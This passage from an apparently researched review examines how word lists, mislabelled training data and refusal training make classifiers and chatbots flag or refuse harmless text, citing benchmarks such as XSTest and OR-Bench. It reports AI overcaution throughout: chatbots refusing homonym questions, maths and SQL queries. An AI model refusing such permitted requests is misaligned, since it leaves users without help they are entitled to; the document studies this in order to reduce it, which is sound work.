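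### Is the crude first stage worth keeping?

The usual argument for starting with a list is that it saves computation. A word search runs quickly on ordinary processors and leaves less than a tenth of the documents for the classifier. Building and running the two-stage filter added 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model.

Running the classifier on every document would have taken at most about 3% of the training computation, based on the published figures and assuming that flagged documents are at least as long as the rest. The percentage shrinks as models grow, because classifying a document takes the same amount of computation while training on it takes more. For a model ten times the size, trained on the same text, it would be about 0.3%. Since the classifier would add so little computation, the main advantage of a term list is that people can inspect it and remove a bad entry.

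When a classifier checks only the documents that a term list flags, it can restore those flagged wrongly but can't find those the list missed. A missing term, or a missing sense of a term, therefore permanently lowers recall. False flags are less harmful at this first stage, which is a reason to make the list broad, but only if the classifier is good and its cutoff isn't so low that it confirms most of the list's mistakes.

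### Removing words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so that each false flag removes less text. Their classifier marks tokens, and training skips the marked ones. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token because, as they point out, only context shows whether "virus" belongs to virology or computer security.

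In one experiment, researchers tried to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens harmed biology less than filtering documents did. Token filtering still weakened biology slightly, but it had no visible effect on other subjects.

The researchers later trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model pretrained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, but the models pretrained with token filtering did not. This is rare direct evidence that the way developers filter pretraining data can affect over-refusal, although the experiment didn't involve word senses.

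Rathi and Radford flipped some of a classifier's labels at random and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. In larger models, removing more text made up for a poor classifier but somewhat weakened other abilities. Sense errors may behave differently from random ones because they recur on the same words. A filter that always mistakes computer viruses for biological ones could remove most of what a model would learn about computer viruses, even if its overall error rate is low.

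False flags could do more harm in the newer method described in *DETER* (2026), which filters out medical text and then trains the model to predict some of it badly. If a wrongly flagged document is chosen for that step, the training could weaken the model's knowledge of a harmless subject. The experiments use the most clearly medical documents where possible, which should make this uncommon, but they don't test how the classifier's error rate affects the results.

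## What a harm classifier learns from mislabelled words

When a taxonomy wrongly labels a text about flu shots "weapons", developers who filter pretraining data delete it, but developers who train a harm classifier keep it, and the classifier learns from the wrong label.

### Where guard models get their labels

A guard model is a classifier that checks the messages going into and out of a chatbot. Developers of recent guard models rely mostly on labels from people and from other language models.

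*GLiGuard* (2026) starts with requests and answers that human annotators marked as safe or unsafe, then uses GPT-4.1 to sort the unsafe ones into 14 harm categories. *DT-Guard* (2026) pools 1.9 million samples from existing datasets and relabels them with a language model. Its developers compare the new labels with the originals, and samples on which repeated votes disagree become "borderline". *CHILLGuard* (2026), on a guard for Chinese, labels samples by the majority vote of four language models. Its developers first machine-translate their English samples, so a mistranslated word can change a sample's meaning before the models label it.

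In *FlexGuard* (2026), a language model scores each text's risk from 0 to 100. The developers then adjust the scores to agree with the safe or unsafe labels in the source datasets. This corrects the scoring model's mistakes, but it can reintroduce an error when the source label is wrong.

None of these steps matches texts against a word list. The closest thing to one is the synonym bank in *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), written for a guard that covers text and images. The guard's 87,000 training samples came with safe or unsafe labels, and three models voted on a risk category for the unsafe ones. The synonym bank is used in exercises where the guard has to name a risk that is missing from its list of categories, and a program scores the name by its similarity to the synonyms. One of the banks for testing lists "Trojan Horse" under malware, but the program compares the synonyms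 only with category names, so the entry can't cause an essay on Homer to be labelled malware.

Word lists can still determine which texts annotators read, as Hatebase's list did for the tweets in Davidson and colleagues' dataset. Pooling many datasets makes such origins hard to trace, so linking a category tree to the labels of a current guard model is an inference, and probably a weak one.

### Random errors and repeated errors

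Classifiers can stay accurate despite many random labelling errors. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) reports that when researchers gave wrong labels to 70% of a set of news stories, BERT's accuracy dropped by only about 10%. The stories covered four topics, so if the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other three, the right topic was still the most common label for each kind of story, at 30% against about 23% for each wrong topic.

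Errors from automatic labelling rules lowered accuracy much more than random errors did. In a set of Hausa texts with 50% wrong labels, accuracy fell by up to 35%, though some of the difference may come from the language and the dataset. The usual methods for handling wrong labels improved accuracy by less than 1.5% over plain BERT. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) cites these results as its reason for leaving random errors out of its experiments.

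Matching words against a harm lexicon produces an extreme form of repeated error. Every sentence with "shot" gets the same label, so a classifier cannot learn from the labels to tell the word's harmless senses from its harmful ones.

*Debiasing Made State-of-the-art* (2023) studies this kind of labelling for ordinary topics. A program assigns each text to the class whose "seed words" occur in it most often, and a classifier trained on the result tends to learn the matching rule. The paper compares this to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker plants training texts so that a trigger word always produces a chosen label. Deleting the seed words from the texts after labelling reduced the problem, and accuracy matched or beat that of the best existing methods.

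Deleting the word might work for "shot" too. "The nurse gave him a flu" would still have the label "weapons", but many other sentences about nurses and flu contain no listed word and count as harmless, so the classifier would probably learn to treat such sentences as harmless. But it would learn nothing about "shot", so it might miss a sentence in which only that word indicates ammunition.

### The learned rate for "shot"

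Suppose a training set has 1,000 sentences with "shot", and the word means ammunition in 5% of them, as in the earlier invented example. A program labels 950 of the sentences, all as "weapons". People label the other 50 correctly, so they mark 5% of them, or 2.5 on average, as "weapons".

Consider a classifier whose only input is whether the word is present. If *n* sentences contain the word and *k* of them have the label "weapons", training chooses the probability *p* that minimises

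−*k* log *p* − (*n* − *k*) log(1 − *p*).

The minimum is at *p* = *k*/*n*, which is just the share of "weapons" labels. Here that is

(950 + 0.05 × 50) / 1,000 = 95.25%.

The classifier therefore gives a sentence with "shot" a 95% chance of being about weapons, although the true share is 5%. Changing the amounts of data gives these results:

| Automatic labels | Human labels | Learned rate |
|---|---|---|
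| 950 | 50 | 95% |
| 9,500 | 50 | 99.5% |
| 950 | 1,056 | 50% |
| 0 | 50 | 5% |

Using ten times as many automatic labels makes the estimate worse. To bring it down to 50%, the developer would need more than a thousand human labels, or need to count each of the existing 50 about 21 times. Discarding the automatic labels and using only the 50 human ones works far better. The estimate would be rough, but its 95% interval would reach no higher than about 16%.

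A model that takes the whole sentence as input can represent "flu shot" and "lead shot" differently, but these labels do little to train it to classify them differently. If 31% of the sentences are about injections, about 295 of those have an automatic "weapons" label and 15 or 16 have a human "harmless" label. The share labelled "weapons" is again 95%, as it is for goals, photographs and drinks. Even if a model separated the senses perfectly, most of the training sentences in each harmless group would still have the wrong label.

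Only sentences without "shot" can help correct the error. A model might learn from them that texts about vaccines and jabs are harmless and extend this to flu shots. But "shot" predicts the automatic labels perfectly, so a model that can use both the word and its context fits the data best by making an exception for the word. Nothing in the labels alone shows that they are wrong, because a developer who wanted to flag every sentence with "shot" would produce the same labels.

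*SS-BERT* (2021) reports that a BERT classifier for toxic comments gave too much weight to words for social groups and too little to the text around them, even though BERT can use context.

Automatically cleaning the labels could backfire. In *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026) used a simple classifier to remove tweets with suspicious labels before training their main classifier on tweets about LGBTQ+ people. If the simple classifier had learned that "shot" is harmful 95% of the time, this method would remove the 47 or so examples correctly labelled "harmless".

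### Other senses: black against white

In June 2020 YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's chess channel for "harmful and dangerous" content, then restored it within a day. YouTube gave no specific reason, but Radić suspected that talk of "black against white" was the cause. *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2020) tested whether hate speech classifiers mistake chess talk for hate speech, using 681,995 comments from five chess channels. One classifier was trained on Davidson and colleagues' dataset of tweets, the other on posts from a white supremacist forum.

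| | Twitter classifier | Forum classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all comments flagged | 1.25% | 0.43% |
| Harmless, in 100 flagged comments | 87 | 82 |
| Hateful | 5 | 15 |
| Unclear | 8 | 3 |

In a separate sample of 1,000 comments that at least one classifier had flagged, 82.4% were harmless. The false positive rate, which is the share of all harmless comments that a classifier flags, was much lower, at about 1.1% for the Twitter classifier and 0.35% for the other.

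One of the harmless comments begins "White's attack on Black is brutal". Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh think that "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" may have triggered the classifiers, but they didn't test this by replacing the words. Most of the false flags are probably sense errors, though the exact share is unknown.

The training labels may well have been correct. On a white supremacist forum, "black" will usually refer to people, and chess pieces may never come up. Correctly labelled posts from such a narrow collection leave out the chess sense as completely as wrong labels would.

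Similar mistakes occur in newer models. The model in *GLiGuard* flagged a question about whether the writer could "charge people for a newsletter" as non-violent crime. Its developers blame trigger words such as "charge", which can also mean accusing someone of a crime. They found the same kind of mistake in the benchmarks' labels, where a question about how to "wipe out the competition" was labelled "unsafe". Sense errors can therefore also come from datasets that were not labelled with a word list. The developers give examples of both kinds of mistake but don't count them.

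### Identity terms

"Gay" usually means the same thing in harmless and abusive sentences, except when it is used as a general put-down. Classifiers still learn to flag it. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that a classifier for Wikipedia discussion pages gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

Human raters had labelled all 127,820 training comments. "Gay" was in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in a test sample were toxic. If the training data had the same share, the proportion of comments with "gay" that were toxic was

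0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%.

The same calculation for "black" gives about 11%. A classifier that used only the word would therefore flag "gay" even if every label were correct. Dixon and colleagues note that their models could take context into account, but the training data had too few harmless examples to make this necessary.

They then tested whether the missing examples were the cause. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to one copy of the training data, chosen to supply harmless uses of the overrepresented terms, and 4,620 random passages to another copy. They measured bias by adding up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate.

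| Training data | Sum of the gaps | Overall performance (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.13 | 0.960 |
| With random passages | 77.72 | 0.957 |
| With harmless uses of the terms | 52.94 | 0.959 |

The chosen passages added less than 4% to the data and reduced the measure by 29%. The same number of random passages didn't reduce it. This is the best evidence that a classifier needs harmless examples of the particular word, not just more data.

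Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, reduced the bias without adding text. They gave training examples different weights to cancel the association between identity terms and abuse. A developer could do something similar for "shot", but would need at least a few harmless examples to weight.

### In-group use and dialect

People sometimes use a slur for their own group without hostility. Whether this reclaimed use counts as a separate sense is debatable, and the wording alone may not show who is speaking.

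Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, turned tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles into 109 templates. They put different slurs into each template and asked gender-queer annotators to judge whether each resulting text was harmful, depending on who wrote it. Five language models did worst on texts with signs that the author belonged to the group. The models' F1 on these texts, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was at most 0.24. The test cases were hard because the researchers had started with tweets that another classifier scored as highly toxic.

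Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues built a system to recognise reclaimed uses of slurs, which had an F1 of 0.31 in English, 0.52 in Spanish and 0.81 in Italian. One English tweet in the dataset contains a word that can be a slur but here is short for a car's "transmission". The only labels available were "reclaimed" and "not reclaimed", and the annotators chose "reclaimed".

Mistakes about one word can affect some groups far more than others. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) examines a variant of a racial slur that often causes false flags. The word appeared in about 2.25% of the tweets that a program associated with African American English and 0.15% of those it associated with white speakers. A classifier that flagged every use would flag 15 times as large a share of the tweets associated with African American English because of this word.

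### Mentioned words

Someone who argues against a hateful claim often has to repeat it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, collected replies of this kind and measured how often classifiers marked them as hate speech:

| System | False positive rate on replies to hate speech |
|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 24.4% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% |
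| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% |

The margins of error are roughly 5 to 10 percentage points, so the order of neighbouring systems is uncertain. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models probably do better.

The researchers separately asked the models whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 misclassified replies to hate speech or misinformation as harmful 15.8% of the time when it got this question wrong and 4.5% of the time when it got it right, but none of these mistakes came from confusing one sense of a word with another.

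### Measurements from 2026

Recent guards make few mistakes on short prompts with harmful-looking words. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts of this kind, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.8% on XSTest for a guard called Arbiter. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.0% for a faster alternative, a difference of two prompts.

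Guard models can wrongly flag harmless prompts more often when the prompts contain several suspicious words instead of one. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tests this with words typical of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text. As the number of these words rose from one to three, the false positive rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6% for Granite and from 0% to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard. ShieldGemma had no false positives, but this may be partly because it flags too little. In the comparison in *GLiGuard*, a version of ShieldGemma had the lowest average score for detecting harmful prompts.

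In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) tested a classifier on 4,000 ordinary news comments, about 8% of which were toxic. It wrongly flagged 118 of the 3,684 harmless comments, or 3.2%. Because so few comments were toxic, those 118 made up 38% of all flags. They also estimated how much each word contributed to a decision. A single word tended to dominate in the false positives they examined, but they don't report how many of the 118 fit this pattern.

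The most detailed recent test is of a commercial filter from Tuteliq. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, had language models write 2,332 messages about fraud, gambling, bullying and similar topics, about half of them harmless. Some of the harmless messages were harmful ones minimally edited to remove, for example, the request for money.

| Harmless messages | Tested | Flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
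| Minimal edits of harmful messages | 171 | 10 | 5.8% |
| Legitimate messages on the same topic | 624 | 8 | 1.3% |
| Warnings and educational texts | 133 | 0 | 0% |
| Accounts of past incidents | 126 | 0 | 0% |
| Unrelated messages | 99 | 0 | 0% |

The 5.8% depends heavily on the mix of languages. The filter flagged 7 of the 36 edited messages written in Ukrainian but only 3 of the 111 in English. Tuzhykov couldn't determine whether the Ukrainian edits had kept more of the harmful content or whether the filter handled them less well.

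The test wasn't designed to find sense errors. Most words in an edited message keep their original meaning, and the difference lies in the writer's intent. Tuteliq engaged a contractor for the study, and the contractor commissioned and paid for it, but Tuteliq had no editorial control.

If 1% of ordinary messages were harmful, 64% to 82% of flags would be false even at these low rates in the three English categories where the filter flagged any harmless messages.

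### When the criterion changes

The same message can be wrongly flagged under one rule and correctly flagged under another. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested four language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three separate criteria. The first covered offensive wording, with exceptions for mild, joking or quoted words. The second covered the writer's harmful intention, and the third covered usable instructions for causing harm.

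Under the wording criterion, all four models made far more false flags than misses on the two datasets whose errors the researchers analysed. On one of these, a set of news comments, accuracy was 57% to 63%, compared with 75% to 92% under the intention criterion. The models had trouble ignoring offensive words even when the rule required it.

The models also confused intention with instructions. A question about how to commit murder and get away with it has a harmful intention but contains no instructions, yet Llama 3.1 marked it unsafe under both criteria. In chatbot conversations where the two criteria required different answers, the models got both right in only 6% to 17% of cases.

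Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, and simple rules turned the scores into those labels. In a check of 200 texts, the majority vote of five people matched the labels 82% of the time for wording, 84% for intention and 98% for instructions.

Guards can also apply a different policy from the one their users want. *TWGuard* (2026) examined 21 false positives of Qwen3Guard on prompts from a Taiwanese setting, and 18 involved politics. One asked the chatbot to play Taiwan's president and analyse the war in Ukraine neutrally. The guard was stricter about political topics than the Taiwanese annotators, which is a difference in policy rather than a word sense error.

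### Which errors come from the labels

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible sources of bias against identity terms: the people who write online, the people who label the texts, and the way developers choose texts for labelling. Only bias from the labellers necessarily involves wrong labels.

Dixon and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of a cause, because they changed the training data and the false positives changed with it. Their experiment traces part of the error to missing harmless examples, but it doesn't show that any of the original labels were wrong.

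The training collections for the classifiers used on the chess comments are known, but Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh didn't check the collections' labels or retrain the classifiers. *GLiGuard* doesn't trace the "charge" error to particular training examples either. The tests of GPT-4, Perspective and the Tuteliq filter measured only their answers, so the systems' errors could come from labels, missing examples or something else.

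A direct test of the effect of sense errors would be fairly simple. Researchers could find every training text with "charge", correct the labels that rest on the wrong sense, and retrain the classifier. As a control, they could instead correct the same number of wrong labels on texts without the word. If false flags on harmless uses of "charge" fell only after the first set of corrections, the sense errors caused them. No published study seems to have done this for word senses.

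## How single words come to trigger refusals

After pretraining, developers teach a chatbot to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. If a question about flu shots gets into that set, the chatbot learns to refuse it. But a chatbot can also learn to refuse such questions when every label in its training data is correct, and most of the published evidence is about this case.

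### Refusal training

Refusal training usually mixes harmful requests with ordinary ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as

α × (total loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (total loss on ordinary requests).

The loss on a request is high when the model gives a low probability to the reply the developer wants, which is a refusal for a harmful request and a helpful answer for an ordinary one. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the model trains only on refusals, so nothing in the data discourages it from refusing everything.

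Developers tend to choose the harmful requests by category. They list things the chatbot shouldn't help with, such as violence or fraud, and collect or generate requests for each. For example, HEx-PHI, one of the test sets that Xue and colleagues use, has 30 requests in each of 11 categories taken from usage policies. Researchers also call such a list a taxonomy, but it classifies harms rather than words. People or language models write the requests as whole sentences, so "shot" in a request about ammunition will normally mean ammunition.

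Wording that the harmful requests share can still become a cue. Suppose a phrase occurs in *h* harmful requests and *b* ordinary ones. A model that could use only that phrase would minimise its loss by refusing with probability

α*h* / (α*h* + (1 − α)*b*).

With α = 0.2, *h* = 30 and *b* = 5, this is 60%. If *b* is zero, it is 100%, no matter how small α is or how many ordinary requests the developer adds. A real model also uses the rest of the request, but a phrase that never occurs with a helpful answer is still an easy cue to learn.

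A phrase can come to trigger refusals even if it sounds harmless. Xue and colleagues give the example of a harmful request for help with a fake testimonial video. The request contains "create a video" and "can you help me", and the model learns during training to associate both phrases with refusal.

### XSTest and its homonyms

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains ten types of harmless questions that sound harmful, with 25 questions of each type. It also includes 200 harmful questions for contrast. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) has a counterpart about killing a person. The early results below combine full refusals with partial ones, in which the model both refuses and answers. Meta's Llama 2 was tested with and without its original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

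| Type of question | Example | Llama 2 with prompt | Llama 2 without | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms | buying a can of coke | 52% | 16% | 0% |
| Figurative language | making someone explode with laughter | 80% | 36% | 0% |
| Safe targets | gutting a fish | 64% | 24% | 0% |
| Safe contexts | building a weapon in Minecraft | 100% | 72% | 4% |
| Definitions | what LSD is | 56% | 4% | 4% |
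| Real discrimination, nonsense group | why white grapes shouldn't have kids | 76% | 56% | 8% |
| Nonsense discrimination, real group | why gay people can't time-travel | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| Historical events | the Trail of Tears | 36% | 4% | 0% |
| Privacy of public figures | Queen Elizabeth II's date of birth | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | James Bond's social security number | 80% | 44% | 56% |

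Of the test's prompt types, only homonyms and figurative language clearly depend on a second meaning. They account for 33 of the 149 refusals by Llama 2 with its system prompt (22%), 13 of the 74 without it (18%) and none of GPT-4's 21. Even in 2023, most over-refusals on this test were not sense errors. For example, a question about a weapon in Minecraft uses "weapon" in roughly its usual sense, and is harmless because the weapon is in a game. These shares depend on the test having equal numbers of each type, though, and Röttger and colleagues point out that people use homonyms in everyday questions far more often than they ask about white grapes having children.

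In one odd partial refusal, Llama 2 was asked about good ways of killing time at an airport. It first declined to promote harmful activities, then listed pleasant ways to pass the time. It evidently refused despite identifying the right meaning, since it went on to answer the question.

Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words. They suggest that "killing" may have appeared mostly in harmful requests in Llama 2's safety training data, but they couldn't check because Meta hadn't published that data. If they are right, a lack of harmless examples containing the word could cause refusals even if every label was correct.

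### OR-Bench

Handwritten tests are small, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing in *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and rewrite each one as five harmless requests. Three other models then voted on whether the rewritten requests were safe. This produced 80,000 harmless requests and a harder set of about 1,300 that at least three leading models had refused.

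Early refusal rates on the full set reached 49% for a version of GPT-3.5 and 73% for Claude 2.1. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings).

OR-Bench is a poorer test of word senses than XSTest because its method keeps the harmful topic and changes the purpose. For example, one rewritten request is about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, and "knife" keeps its usual meaning.

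Some refusals on the hard set may also be correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewritten requests were still harmful, 1.8% of those that passed the vote would be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that is about 1,440 requests, more than the whole hard set. Models refuse harmful requests more readily, so choosing the most-refused requests would tend to select the harmful ones.

### Scores from 2026

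Current models refuse almost nothing on XSTest. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) put the questions from several tests to six commercial models once each in August 2026. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as one.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard set | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
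| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

Jordan doesn't split the scores by type of question, but three of the models scored at most 0.4% on XSTest, which is one question out of 250. Those models therefore refused at most one of the 25 homonym questions.

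These percentages cover only refusals that the chatbot wrote. A separate classifier blocked another 1.2% of XSTest questions sent to Opus 5, 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench set and 13.0% of FalseReject. The classifier accounted for nearly three quarters of the unanswered requests in the hard OR-Bench set. If a user can't get a reply about flu shots, the cause may therefore be the kind of guard model mistake described in the previous section rather than anything the chatbot learned.

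Few published results for 2026 are broken down by question type. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports which XSTest questions three language models newly refused after the researchers added a defence against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. The new refusals were concentrated in questions about historical events and the privacy of public figures. One model also became more sensitive to definitions and to nonsensical questions about discrimination. The paper doesn't single out homonyms.

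Results by topic support the same conclusion. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that models refused 16.3% of harmless borderline questions about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those on sensitive history or politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. Questions about shooting, killing or drugs seem to belong mostly in the illegal activities group. *SSP-Bench* also reports no clear relationship between its over-refusal scores and those on XSTest, so a nearly perfect XSTest score is weak evidence of how a model handles other kinds of harmless question.

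Fresh refusal training can bring the problem back. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports on a model trained to answer every harmful request with a fixed refusal. Right after this training, the model refused 23 of XSTest's harmless questions (9.2%) and 76% of its harmful ones. The commercial models refused one to seven of the harmless questions.

### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues tried to find the harmless wording that refusal training turns into a cue to refuse. They gave each harmful training request to GPT-4o and told it to list the harmless events in the request, then rewrite it with as few changes as possible so that only the harmless content remained. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. If GPT-4o refused to answer the rewritten request, the program repeated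 the extraction. They call the final version a refusal trigger.

A trigger in this sense is a whole request rather than a single word. The extraction also removes harmful-sounding words, such as "steal", and keeps "filing cabinet". A sense error would instead involve a harmful-sounding word that stays in the request and has a harmless meaning.

Next, they had GPT-4o rewrite the triggers so that they resembled the original requests less and less. They tested all the versions on a variant of Llama 3 that refused very little before the new training:

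| Request | Before training | After, α = 0.2 | After, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Any elements dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

The last column is uninformative because a model trained only on refusals refuses nearly everything. With α = 0.2, the refusal rate falls from 71% to 45% as the requests become less similar to the harmful ones. Paraphrasing alone makes almost no difference, which suggests that the model learned the content of the requests more than their exact words.

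Xue and colleagues then examined the hidden states of a version of Llama 2 after refusal training. A hidden state is the long list of numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a request. They compared the hidden states for ordinary requests from a collection called Koala with those for the triggers, using the last token of each request and averaging over the layers from the fifteenth up. For each request, they took the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most similar triggers. The requests the model refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered.

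They interpret this as evidence that the triggers act as anchors for refusal, but there is a simpler explanation. The model had trained on refusals alone and refused about 95% of the triggers. By the last token of a request, its hidden state probably already reflects whether it is about to refuse, so two requests that it will refuse would have similar hidden states even if they had nothing else in common.

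### Adding harmless examples

The stronger evidence comes from changing the training data. In place of general-purpose ordinary requests, Xue and colleagues used the triggers themselves, paired with helpful answers. There were only 248 of these, against about 22,000 ordinary requests from a standard collection called Alpaca. The results for the Llama 3 variant were:

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With triggers |
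|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused: | | | |
| Koala | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless part | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| School maths problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries (SQL) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard set | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused: | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful part | 80.0% | 0% | 3.0% |
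| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The triggers removed most of the unnecessary refusals on some tests but let through a few more harmful requests. According to the paper's text, the refusal rates are below their level before training, but every rate in this table is above it. A model that refuses 96% of school maths problems is far worse than any on the market, so the improvement might be much smaller for a model whose developers had already balanced its training.

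When the researchers used the less similar rewrites as the harmless examples, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55% and then 60%. Harmless examples therefore work best when they closely resemble the harmful ones, much as Dixon and colleagues found for classifiers.

Xue and colleagues discuss word senses once in the study, noting that "inject", "drop" and "execute" sound dangerous but are ordinary SQL terms. They suggest that this ambiguity explains why their method worked so well on technical questions. That explanation is doubtful, because the refusal rate fell just as far on school maths problems, which seldom contain such words.

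*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach on a much larger scale, with about 15,000 training examples in 44 harm categories. A language model first extracted the people, places, objects and concepts from harmful requests and linked them in a graph. Another model used the graph to write harmless requests that sounded harmful, and a third judged whether each was really unsafe. The dataset included a request only if at least one of several test models refused it and a final check confirmed that it was harmless.

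The graph is a kind of harm lexicon, but the program uses it to find suspicious terms and write harmless sentences with them. A developer with a word list full of sense errors could do the same. "Shot", "slug" and "round" would be good starting points for harmless training requests.

The two methods also differ in the answers they train models to give. Xue and colleagues pair their triggers with straightforward help. An answer in FalseReject first distinguishes the safe and unsafe readings of the request, then explains the safe one, gives guidance on the risky one and closes with a caution. That seems sensible for a question about lock-picking, but it would be a nuisance to someone asking about flu shots, who doesn't need to hear about ammunition.

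Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that training on these examples substantially reduced unnecessary refusals without harming safety or general ability. FalseReject was also a hard test for the models of early 2025. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer than half of its harmless requests, while DeepSeek-R1 answered 87.5%. Refusal rates are high partly because at least one model had already refused each request.

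*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes another proposed remedy, contrastive refinement. The paper attributes over-refusal to the superficial similarity between harmless and harmful requests, and uses the Python process as its example.

### Replacing one word

Replacing a word tests more directly whether it causes a refusal. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tried this on eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless requests from OR-Bench's hard set that a model had refused, and replaced one word in each with a synonym that has no harmful associations. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. As a control, they replaced a word that had little effect on refusal, which changed the rate by at most 2 points.

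To find which word in a request contributes most to a refusal, researchers first measured how harmful words change a model's hidden state. They added one of 24 harmful words, such as "bomb", to the end of each of 96 prompts, and compared the result with the same prompt ending in a neutral word, such as "garden". The average difference between the hidden states, taken just before the model starts its answer, gives a direction. Pushing the hidden state along that direction made refusals more common, and pushing it the other way made them less common. The researchers could then delete each word of a request in turn and see which deletion moved the hidden state furthest away from refusal.

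In another experiment, they gave every word in the vocabulary a score, which is how far it moves the hidden state along that direction when added to a prompt. They then replaced the highest-scoring word in each harmless request. The last two columns show the drop in the refusal rate in percentage points:

| Model | Refused before | Drop, highest-scoring word | Drop, control word |
|---|---|---|---|
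| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 33.1% | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 62.9% | 24.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 92.9% | 27.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.7% | 23.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.7% | 28.7 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7% | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 87.9% | 26.1 | 2.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48.1% | 20.4 | 3.3 |

Removing a single word cut each model's refusal rate by 25% to 44% of its original value, but most of the refusals remained. Qwen3.5-4B still refused about 65% of these requests without the word.

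Part of the drop may also come from changes in meaning. A model that did not help write the synonyms judged that only 61% of the requests in the first experiment, and 33% in the second, still had the same meaning. A more lenient judge accepted 79% and 53%. For the control words, the two judges accepted between 81% and 97%. On the requests that both judges accepted, the drop was 2 to 16 points in the first experiment and 5 to 20 in the second. The effect is therefore real but smaller than the overall results suggest.

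Replacing a word with an unambiguous synonym could also help find sense errors, but the study doesn't sort the words by sense. If "murder" becomes "death" in a question about a detective novel, the refusal may disappear even though "murder" had its usual meaning. On 100 harmless XSTest questions, where second meanings are more common, the drop in refusals was between 0.6 and 13.1 points. The paper gives no separate figure for the questions with homonyms.

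### Scores without context

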